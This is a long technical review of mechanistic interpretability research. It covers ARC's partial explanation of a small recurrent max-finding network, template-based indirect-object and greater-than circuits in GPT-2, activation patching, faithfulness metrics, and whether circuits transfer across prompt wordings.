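| 1 | The same as neuron 7, but leaving out the third-latest number | 1 |

In every case, the maximum also includes zero, so it can't be negative.

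The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is always the largest number so far. When a new number arrives, neuron 2 takes the value of this sum. Neuron 4 subtracts the sum from the new number, and ReLU turns the result into zero if the new number is not larger. Neurons 6, 7 and 1 then combine these values and subtract the new number. ARC could work out what these neurons do because neurons 2, 4, 6 and 7 receive almost nothing from neurons outside this group, and neuron 1 receives almost nothing except from those four.

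Maximums that each leave out one number are useful for this task because the maximum that leaves out the largest number is the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these maximums with 22 hidden neurons, and the network was right 99 per cent of the time.

ARC could not extend this account to the whole trained network. Most of the other 11 neurons have strong connections to many others, so it is hard to isolate a few at a time. The trained network also has only 16 neurons, too few for the method used in the handmade network, and ARC couldn't match most of them to neurons in its own design. The descriptions in the table are approximations, and their errors matter more for neurons that depend on several others. Even for the neurons it could describe, ARC had no way to estimate the network's accuracy from the descriptions.

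### Later attempts

ARC challenged readers to estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. It proposed testing a method on many versions of the network with random noise added to the weights, to rule out lucky guesses.

Two readers posted partial accounts in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that four of the neurons closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the four neurons' values, but the reader had not fully worked out how the network's weights produce it and had not looked at most of the other neurons.

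Martin Keane found that the network is right every time when all the inputs except the two largest are zero, which made its behaviour much easier to study. He described how the hidden state could encode a position by following a spiral path over time. He then worked out which neurons are active after each large input. Once these are known, the rest of the calculation is linear, but it is a different linear calculation for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy.

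His finding about zeroed inputs also shows why the challenge is hard. The network's errors seem to come from the smaller numbers interfering with the two largest. A good estimate has to include these errors, but an explanation that covers only the two largest numbers would predict an accuracy of 100 per cent.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, asked Keane whether he could turn his account into an estimate of the accuracy by deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Hilton later wrote that he had seen no specific work on these networks in the previous six months apart from the comments. He called the progress "fairly marginal" and did not think anyone was much closer to meeting the challenge.

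ARC has met the same standard for wide networks with random weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates of these networks' average output that are made without running the networks and are more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computing. In 2026, ARC opened a contest to improve on these methods. But networks with random weights have not learned anything, and ARC is still trying to extend the methods to trained ones. It expects recurrent networks to be much harder even with random weights, because they reuse the same weights at every step, which can create structure that is very unlikely when each layer has its own weights.

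### Is the standard or the network to blame?

ARC asks for much more than most researchers do. In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series of small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, the goal is to work out which algorithm each network has learned. Researchers who study circuits usually measure a circuit's faithfulness by running the network on examples, so they don't have to deduce accuracy from the weights. They may also leave small deviations unexplained, as Nanda and colleagues did with 5 per cent of the variation in the modular-addition network's logits.

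*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual ways of judging an explanation ad hoc and proposes an intermediate standard with four conditions. Each step of the explanation should match the corresponding part of the network, and so should the whole chain of steps up to that point. The network's answer should also stay the same when the explanation's result replaces the network's own, both for single steps and for chains. An investigator estimates from test inputs how often each condition fails. The conditions on chains matter because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps fails on 1 per cent of inputs, the whole explanation could fail on as many as 10 per cent. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues tested single steps but not chains.

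These conditions are demanding, but they rely on sampling, so an investigator can observe that errors rarely build up without having to explain why. This avoids the problem that made the shorter proofs fail and that ARC has not solved for its largest case.

ARC's standard accounts for some of the difficulty. In other work, the readers' accounts of the 432-weight network would count as real progress, and a formula that explains 99.2 per cent of the variation in four neurons would be a good result. ARC's goal also differs from that of most researchers. It requires an explanation that an algorithm can use to make good estimates, even if the explanation is as long and unreadable as the network's weights. A network could therefore pass ARC's test without anyone understanding it in the ordinary sense, or fail the test even though someone has a useful understanding of it.

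The network is also hard to explain by ordinary standards. Keane found that ablating almost any neuron greatly reduces its accuracy, so there is no small circuit to isolate, and nobody has yet explained what all 16 neurons do. The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. Gross and colleagues' transformers each have 8,320 weights, about 19 times as many as this network, yet one sentence is enough to say how they find the largest number. This is partly because their task is easier and partly because a single attention head does nearly all the computation in one step, while the recurrent network uses the same 16 neurons ten times in a row to keep track of both sizes and positions.

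ARC's handmade network could help separate the two causes, because it does the same task and its designers know what each of its 22 neurons is for. If ARC's methods could estimate its 99 per cent accuracy as efficiently as sampling, the untidiness of the trained network would be the main obstacle. If they could not, even a complete description of the mechanism would not be enough to meet the standard.

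## What do templates provide that ordinary text does not?

Gross and colleagues could run their small network on every possible input, which nobody can do with a model that reads English. A researcher can, however, take one sentence, turn some of its words into slots, and have a script fill the slots from lists. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, did this with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The lists contained 16 names, 7 places and 7 objects. There are 16 choices for the person who receives the object, 15 for the person who gives it, and two orders in which the opening clause can mention them. With the places and objects, this makes

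16 × 15 × 7 × 7 × 2 = 23,520

different prompts from a single sentence. Wang and colleagues had 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. Their script could produce 100 × 99 × 2 × 15 = 297,000 combinations of names, order and template before it had chosen a place or an object.

A large collection of ordinary text also contains many sentences in which one person gives something to another. But they differ in length, vocabulary and grammar all at once, so if a model treats two of them differently, it is hard to tell why.

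### Labels, positions and answers

The rule for this task is to find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The script chooses the names, so it can store the right answer with each prompt, and nobody has to label the data by hand. It can also store the role of each word. In the example, John is the subject, Mary is the indirect object, and the final "to" is where the model has to answer. Researchers need these roles to look inside the model. To measure how strongly a head attends from the final "to" to the second "John", they have to know where the second mention of the subject is in every prompt.

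In a template, the repeated subject is always in the same place. The second "John" is the tenth token of the example, counting the comma, and the repeated name is still the tenth token when the script changes the names to Tom and Jane. A researcher can therefore average an attention head's output at the tenth token over thousands of prompts to get its typical output for a repeated subject. In ordinary sentences, the tenth tokens would be a mixture of verbs, commas and names.

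A template keeps words in the same positions only if every filler has the same number of tokens. Munigety found that GPT-2 splits unusual names such as Bartholomew into two or three tokens, which shifts everything that follows. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using only single-token names, places and objects. Word positions still differ between templates, so they calculated averages separately for each template.

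The answer is one token and has one obvious alternative, so the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". As with "Paris" and "Rome", the subtraction largely removes whatever raises both logits, which here is a general tendency to predict a name or to repeat a word from earlier in the sentence. A researcher can also calculate how much each head adds to the difference, apart from a final rescaling step.

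Averaging over many fillings of a template removes the effects of particular words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model always gives "Mary" a logit 0.4 higher than "John", whatever the sentence. If the logit difference between the right and wrong names would otherwise be 3, it is 3.4 when Mary is right and 2.6 when John is right. A script can use every pair of names in both roles, which brings the average back to 3.

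An average can also hide the effect of a single word. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts with eight possible objects, and counted an answer as correct only if the model's next word was the right name. The model was right on 79.7 per cent of the prompts, but it failed on 42 of the 45 where the object was "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255. One possible reason is that "the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car". A comparison between the two names would not count predicting "the" as a mistake, so the result doesn't contradict the 99.3 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported. Because the object had its own slot, Moghadasi and Ghaderi could isolate the problem by sorting the failures by object, which would be much harder with ordinary text.

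### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues assign each of the 26 heads in their circuit to one of seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Active at | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | the word after the first "John" | record which word came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | the second "John" | locate the first "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | the second "John" | locate the first "John" by another route |
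| S-inhibition heads | 4 | the final "to" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | the final "to" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | the final "to" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | the final "to" | replace name movers that are missing |

The model detects the repetition at the second "John" in two ways. The duplicate token heads attend directly to the first "John". The induction heads attend to the word after it, "and", where a previous token head has recorded that the word before was "John". Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence, which here would mean predicting "and" again. Instead, the model uses their output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how it does this.

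The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) then carry this information to the final "to" by attending to the second "John", which receives about half of their attention on average. Their output enters the part of the name mover heads that determines where they attend, and reduces their attention to "John". The name movers then attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name into the output.

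Wang and colleagues used the weights to check whether the name movers copy names, calculating what each head would output if it attended only to one given name. For all three heads, that name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also gave the model random token sequences whose second half repeated the first. Two of the duplicate token heads again attended to the earlier copy of the current token, so their behaviour isn't limited to sentences about giving.

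Two groups in the circuit don't correspond to any step of the rule. The negative name movers work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong. The backup name movers mostly act when the main ones are absent. Wang and colleagues noticed them only because ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by just 5 per cent. An investigator who started from the three-step rule would have had no reason to expect either group.

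### Patching a matched pair

A template can also supply a counterfactual prompt, which is a copy of a prompt that differs in one respect. For example:

- Original: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- Counterfactual: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

The two prompts differ in only one token. They have the same grammar, setting and opening clause, and both call for a name, so any component that deals only with these things should behave the same way on both.

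Activation patching uses such a pair to find the components that matter for the difference. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model. The logit differences in this example are invented, and each is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

1. Run the original prompt and save the activations. The logit difference is 3.
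2. Run the counterfactual prompt. The logit difference is −3, because the model now prefers "John".
3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but replace one head's output with the output saved from the original prompt. The logit difference is now −1.5.

The effect of the head is the share of the gap that the replacement closes:

(patched − counterfactual) / (original − counterfactual) = (−1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.25

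Restoring this one head moves the model a quarter of the way back to its original answer. A researcher repeats the third run for each of the 144 heads and averages the results over many pairs. An effect can be greater than 1, or negative if the head pushes the model away from the right answer.

The result depends on what the counterfactual changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several possible changes for this task, including most of those in the table. The original names, in order, are John, Mary and John.

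| Names in the counterfactual | What changes | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | the right name, and whether it comes first or second | heads that carry the name or its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | the right name, which still comes second | heads that carry the name |
| Mary, John, John | the position of the right name, which is still Mary | heads that carry the position |
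| John, Mary, Alice | no name occurs twice | heads that detect the repetition |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | all the names, and none occurs twice | all heads that matter for the task |

Munigety used pairs of prompts with different names in the same arrangement. Patching had the strongest effects at the final "to" in the three name movers (1.02, 0.32 and 0.11) and in one of the negative name movers (−0.54), which Munigety calls a backup head. This makes sense because name movers carry the name itself. Heads that carry only its position would produce nearly the same output on both prompts, so patching them would change little.

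Wang and colleagues used counterfactuals to settle a question that they could not have answered by watching the model on normal prompts. The S-inhibition heads might pass on the repeated name ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the first name"). In every normal prompt, both instructions lead to the same answer. So Wang and colleagues took the output of these heads from altered prompts and patched it into the original ones. With random names in the same arrangement, the position was still correct but the name was useless, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the first two names swapped, the name was still correct but the position was wrong, and the logit difference fell to −0.99, so the model on average preferred the wrong name. Over six combinations, the logit difference was approximately

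2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 if the information is correct and −1 if it points to the other person, and the name variable is 0 if the name is unrelated. The heads therefore pass on both, but the position has more than twice the effect.

Without a matched prompt, a researcher can add random noise to the activations that represent a word. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the word and found that the two methods identified different heads. With noise, one of the duplicate token heads seemed to harm the model's performance, though it normally helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts heads by producing activations unlike those the model normally processes. After a word swap, the model still processes an ordinary sentence, and the name movers attend to the new answer as they did to the old one.

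The choice of measurement also affects which components are detected. When Zhang and Nanda swapped words, they detected both negative name movers by measuring the logit difference, but only one by measuring the probability of the right answer. This is probably because the right answer's probability is already close to zero in the counterfactual run, so a head that lowers it further has little visible effect.

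Even with swapped words and the logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers. To find the full circuit, Wang and colleagues used a finer method, path patching, which changes what one head passes to another while leaving its other connections alone. They started with the heads that directly affect the logits, then looked for the heads that affect those, and worked back to the repeated name.

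The direction of patching can also change the result. Copying a component's activation from the original run into the counterfactual run tests whether that component is enough to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if the answer requires two heads together, restoring just one does nothing, but disrupting either one damages the answer. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one restores the answer and disrupting one does nothing. Name movers and their backups are close to the second case, so a researcher who only disrupts heads one at a time will underestimate their importance.

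### How good is the circuit?

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it and measured the logit difference again. One can express its faithfulness as a ratio:

faithfulness = average logit difference of the circuit / average logit difference of the full model

The full model's average was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the faithfulness was 3.10 / 3.56, or 87 per cent.

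This measurement also depends on the templates. Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These averages still carry the information that a name should come next, so the 87 per cent measures only how well the circuit chooses between two names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the task can't be separated from the method of ablation, and that a researcher who also wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name should set the other outputs to zero.

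Miller and colleagues also showed how much the faithfulness score depends on the method of ablation. The circuit scored lower when they replaced each output with one from a single three-name prompt instead of an average. When they ablated connections between components instead of whole heads, the typical score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name by a larger margin than the full model did. This is worrying because Wang and colleagues' explanation is about connections, so ablating connections is the test that matches it best. Scores over 100 per cent also occur on other tasks. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit for ambiguous sentences with a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348 per cent.

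The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. The ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.5, or 80 per cent. But the ratios for the two prompts are 50 and 200 per cent, which average 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the average of ratios. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the full model was almost undecided, which put the denominator close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single prompts.

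Completeness is a harder test. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing some of its heads should have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. Wang and colleagues couldn't try every set of heads, so they tried random sets, whole groups, and sets found by searching for the worst case. The circuit and the model remained similar for the random sets and the groups. But for the worst set found, their logit differences were 3.09 apart, which is 87 per cent of the full model's original logit difference. The sets from the search mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

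To test minimality, they looked for a situation in which each head matters, taking the heads one at a time. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value in at least one test, though many of the backup heads had only small effects.

They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was 0.1 from the full model's, closer than the full circuit's. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the worst-case search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

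*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding backup heads that a circuit leaves out. It ablates each head once with the name movers in place and once without them, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. This ranking placed a known backup head above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for the best method that only examined the intact model. Adding the heads it found to an incomplete circuit reduced the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

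Wang and colleagues also say they don't know exactly what the position signal consists of, or why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They left the MLP layers out of their explanation too. Removing a single MLP layer after the first made little difference, but removing all of them except the first changed the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The circuit explains well how attention heads move information about names, but it doesn't cover everything the model needs to answer.

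### Many right answers in one template

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used a template for a task with more than one right answer. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit number greater than 32 is a sensible continuation. They filled the first slot with one of 120 nouns for things that can last, such as "dynasty" or "pilgrimage". They also left out years that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as a single token, since the model would not normally receive those years split in two.

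Hanna and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the later years and subtracted those of the other years, because a logit difference between two answers would be a poor measure here. Their measure ranges from −100 to 100 per cent, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 per cent. For the counterfactual, they replaced the last two digits of the starting year with 01. Nearly every year is a valid ending after "1701", so a component that receives this input will also raise the probabilities of years that are too early for the original sentence.

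With these pairs they found a circuit in which a few attention heads bring the starting year to the end of the sentence and the last four MLP layers raise the probabilities of later years. When the rest of the model received the 01 prompts, the score was still 72.7 per cent. When only the circuit received them, the score fell to −36.6 per cent. It is less clear how the MLP layers compare the years. No single neuron does it, but the ten most important neurons in one of the layers together produce a rough version of the comparison.

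### More fillings or more wordings?

Hanna and colleagues tested the model on 10,000 sentences. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples:

standard error = standard deviation / √(number of prompts)

The scores of individual sentences had a standard deviation of 19.3 percentage points, so the average would be uncertain by about 1.9 points with 100 sentences and about 0.19 with 10,000. But all 10,000 sentences describe something lasting from one year to another, so the smaller error applies only to that wording. If a template has 23,520 possible prompts, a researcher could run all of them and have no sampling error, but would still have tested only one sentence pattern.

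If the average result also varies from one wording to another, the uncertainty about wordings in general has two parts:

standard error = √(τ² / T + σ² / n)

Here σ is the standard deviation between fillings of the same template, τ is the standard deviation between the averages of different templates, T is the number of templates and n is the total number of prompts. More fillings reduce only the part that contains n. With invented values of σ = 2 and τ = 1, the results are:

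| Templates | Prompts in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| 60 | 100 | 0.24 |

Having four times as many templates helps more than having a hundred times as many prompts. With a single template, a researcher can't estimate τ, because there is no other template whose average can be compared with the first.

The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that the templates are a random sample of the wordings of interest. Wang and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. All 15 end in "to", and in 13 of them one person gives the other an object. Writing more templates with the same pattern would increase T without adding much variety.

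Wang and colleagues gave an example of what this can miss. Their circuit depends on detecting a repeated name, so they wrote prompts in which both names occur twice, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives her something. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4 per cent of these prompts, compared with 0.7 per cent of the originals. The figure was only 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about John, so the added length was not the cause. More fillings of the 15 templates could not have exposed this weakness, because the receiver's name occurs only once in each.

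## Does an explanation found on one template hold for other wordings?

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates for indirect object identification but looked for a single circuit behind all of them. Many later studies have also assumed that a model has one mechanism for any set of prompts that a person could solve by one rule. But training rewards a model only for predicting the next token well, so the model could have one method for sentences that begin "When Mary and John" and another for sentences that begin "While John and Mary".

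Researchers now often find circuits automatically, and the usual procedure relies on the assumption that every prompt shares the same mechanism. A program estimates how much each connection between two components contributes to the answer on each prompt, averages these estimates over all the prompts, and keeps the connections whose averages are furthest from zero. In a hypothetical example, a connection contributes 1 on half of the prompts and nothing on the rest. Its average of 0.5 may put it in the circuit, where it looks like part of a mechanism that every prompt shares. If it instead contributes 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average is 0 and the program drops it, although it matters on every prompt.

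Researchers can test whether two templates share a mechanism by finding a circuit for each and measuring the circuits' overlap or transfer. *Overlap* is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections with 70 in common have an overlap of 70/130, or 0.54. *Transfer* is how well the circuit from one template works on prompts from the other when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A circuit may fail to transfer despite a large overlap if it lacks a few essential connections, or transfer despite a small one if the network has several routes to the same result.

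### Circuits that change with the template

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured how much the circuits found for single prompts overlap. One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement, in which the model should continue "The keys from the cabinets" with a plural verb. They found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts from different templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits for indirect object identification also depended on the template, both in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M, a language model of similar size.

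The grammar of the agreement templates suggests one possible reason. In "The keys from the cabinets", the verb agrees with the second word, so an attention head has to move the information that "keys" is plural to the end of the prompt. Another template produces prompts like "The teachers the parent", which could continue "likes are here". The same grammatical rule applies, but the next verb agrees with the last word, so no attention head has to move the information.

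Wu and colleagues also tested two circuits on each other's prompts, "The teachers the parent" and "The senators like to watch television shows and". The circuits had an overlap of only 0.13. The score was the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones. On the senators prompt, the full model scored 0.35 and the circuit from the teachers prompt scored 0.26, which is fairly good for circuits with so little in common. Transfer failed in the other direction. On the teachers prompt, the full model scored 0.12, the prompt's own circuit scored 0.07, and the circuit from the senators prompt scored −0.22, which means it favored the wrong verb forms.

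Wu and colleagues interpret the negative score as the circuit pushing the model in the wrong direction, but the circuit may simply contribute nothing. In their test, everything outside the circuit keeps its activations from a counterfactual prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb, so a circuit with no effect would probably also get a negative score.

They argue that because the number of possible templates is unlimited, it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, and nobody can be sure what editing a known circuit will do on a new wording. The warning about editing is reasonable. The argument about finding a comprehensive circuit is weaker, because an unlimited number of wordings doesn't imply an unlimited number of mechanisms. Their own agreement templates formed only two clearly separate groups.

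Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse transformers, which are trained with most of their weights at zero, would use one circuit for all templates. Other researchers had found that training models this way made their circuits smaller. Wu and colleagues tested such models on two Python programming tasks. In one, the model had to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Circuits from different templates had an average overlap of about 0.37 in two ordinary models and between 0.21 and 0.34 in ten sparse ones. Among the sparse models, overlap rose as the number of non-zero weights fell. But overlap between circuits for different tasks rose too, so the sparser models may have had to use the same components for more purposes.

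### Which changes matter depends on the model

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked at which features of an indirect-object sentence affect the circuit. Their method traces a circuit from a single prompt, starting with a head that attends to a particular word. It removes contributions from earlier components, the most influential first, until that attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that made the head attend to that word, and the method then traces their origins in the same way.

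The prompts combined 15 wordings with both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, depending on whether the receiver came first or second in the sentence. Wording made no clear difference within a cluster. This result did not carry over to Pythia-160M, where the circuits formed smaller clusters that matched the wordings.

One of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small received very different signals depending on whether the receiver's name came first or second. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, which led the name mover to attend to "Kelly". When the receiver came first, this mark couldn't identify the right name, and the signals represented more general features, such as words in parallel structures. A language model wrote these descriptions after seeing examples,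 and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive but not conclusive. They may still explain the position signal that Wang and colleagues had measured but couldn't describe.

This makes it hard to say whether the two orders have the same circuit. They share the name mover, which may well copy the name it attends to in both orders, but an account of how it finds that name holds for only one. Franco and colleagues saw something similar in a multilingual model with prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits clustered first by the order of the names and then by language, because the same components often carried different signals in different languages.

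### Testing transfer

Comparing the parts of two circuits doesn't show whether one would work in place of the other. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They made 32 variants of four tasks and compared pairs of variants that differed in only one respect. In one task, entity binding, the prompt lists the object in each box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "key". The researchers counted transfer from one variant to a second as a failure if the first variant's circuit was less faithful on the second than the second's own circuit, by more than sampling noise would explain.

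| Task | Example of a change | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | two people or three | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | which box the question is about | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | two numbers or three | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | length of the pattern | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. For indirect object identification, only three of 21 pairs transferred both ways. But failure in one direction doesn't necessarily mean the model uses two separate mechanisms, since one mechanism can include the other. In Llama, a circuit found on prompts that add three numbers also worked for two numbers, but a circuit found on prompts that add two numbers didn't work for three. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are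 the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms.

Some circuits did much worse on questions that differed from the ones they were found on. One circuit in Qwen was found on questions about the first of eight boxes. It scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth box, where 0 is the result with everything ablated and 1 is the full model's result. The score dropped even though finding the named box and saying what is in it follows the same rule for every position.

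Overlap predicted these results poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Each circuit contained 5 per cent of the model's connections, and two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of about 0.03. Even circuits that failed in both directions typically shared about 62 per cent of their connections, compared with about 70 per cent for those that worked in both.

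### Two mechanisms in one circuit

Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can have a high faithfulness score without being a single mechanism. They ran the discovery program on a set of Llama prompts, half additions and half entity-binding questions, and compared the resulting circuit with those from each task alone.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
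|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits from the separate tasks hardly work on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit works on both about as well as the specialised ones. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28 per cent were in both of the other circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither. The researchers knew that these prompts came from two tasks. But if a model used two methods for what researchers regard as one task, the program would combine them in the same way, and researchers could not tell from the score that it had done so.

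Much of a circuit can be dispensable. The mixed circuit was the same size as the addition circuit and just as faithful on addition, yet it contained only 43 per cent of the addition circuit's connections.

Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. Their program groups prompts for which similar connections matter, without using variant labels, and then finds a circuit for each group. It separated different tasks perfectly. It also largely separated the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, although they had set the number of groups. For four of these seven pairs, different circuits clearly worked for different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the groups weren't consistently more informative than random ones.

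### Different circuits that do the same thing

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a reason for caution about all comparisons based on overlap. Their task was to copy a sequence. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words and then the first five again, and should then output the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. They tested four ranges of word frequency and a mixed control, with three runs of each on each of five Pythia models, and obtained 75 circuits.

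The circuits for rare and common words differed, but circuits also differed between repeated runs with words of the same frequency. In the largest model, circuits overlapped by 0.39 on average between runs in the same condition and by 0.37 between conditions. Without the repeated runs, a researcher might have taken the 0.37 overlap as clear evidence of different mechanisms.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the differences contributed by adding the connections that the program had found in only one condition to those that all five shared. These extra connections improved accuracy in the other conditions by between 81 and 97 per cent as much as in their own, which suggests that they were not specialised for, say, rare words. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most conditions shared were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The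 researchers conclude that the program finds one of many equivalent circuits each time, and that small differences between prompts affect which one it finds.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to answer from a memorised list after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference.

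Whole circuits were not fully interchangeable, however. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for less common words got 92 per cent of answers right on more common words, but circuits for more common words got only 72 per cent right on less common ones. Rai and colleagues might have counted such a pair as transferring one way only. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to size, because the circuits for less common words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for more common words. Size would not explain one-way transfer in Rai and colleagues' pairs, because their circuits were all the same fraction of the model.

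The two sets of results don't directly conflict, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the template, whereas Rai and colleagues changed the order, number or position of things. Rai and colleagues' most similar task, completing a repeated sequence, was also the only one in which every pair transferred both ways. Models may have a general mechanism for copying. Random variation between runs can't easily explain why Wu and colleagues found substantial overlap within each of two groups of agreement templates but almost none between the groups.

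Whether a circuit seems to transfer also depends on how strictly researchers test it. The strict test keeps only the connections in the circuit, while a more lenient one keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the lenient test could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit may therefore seem to transfer because of these extra connections, when its own would not be enough.

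### An agreement circuit that carries over

One circuit has held up well on new sentences. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion weights. They found the circuit using prompts such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is". It has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons process whether the subject is singular or plural, the head carries this information to the end of the prompt, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb.

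They measured the circuit's necessity and sufficiency on other kinds of sentence. *Necessity* is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they replace the circuit's activations with average ones. To measure *sufficiency*, they replaced the circuit's activations with those from a matched sentence with the other form of the subject, such as "keys" for "key". A sufficiency score of 100 per cent means that this swap changes the model's preference as much as changing the word itself.

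| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase between subject and verb ("The key to the cabinet") | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause in which the subject acts | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause in which someone else acts | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The results for the new templates and the Wikipedia sentences were close to those for the original template. The circuit also worked with new subjects and verbs, and after most other changes to the templates. It failed when Yao and colleagues added an adverb at the end of the prompt, even though the adverb doesn't change which verb form is correct.

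This circuit transfers well, whereas Wu and colleagues found agreement circuits with almost no overlap. The two studies used different models, but their templates also differed in a relevant way. In most of Yao and colleagues' sentences, other words separate the subject from the verb, so the model has to carry information forward from one to the other. The circuit did worst on the one template with no words in between. In several of Wu and colleagues' templates, the verb agrees with the last word of the prompt.

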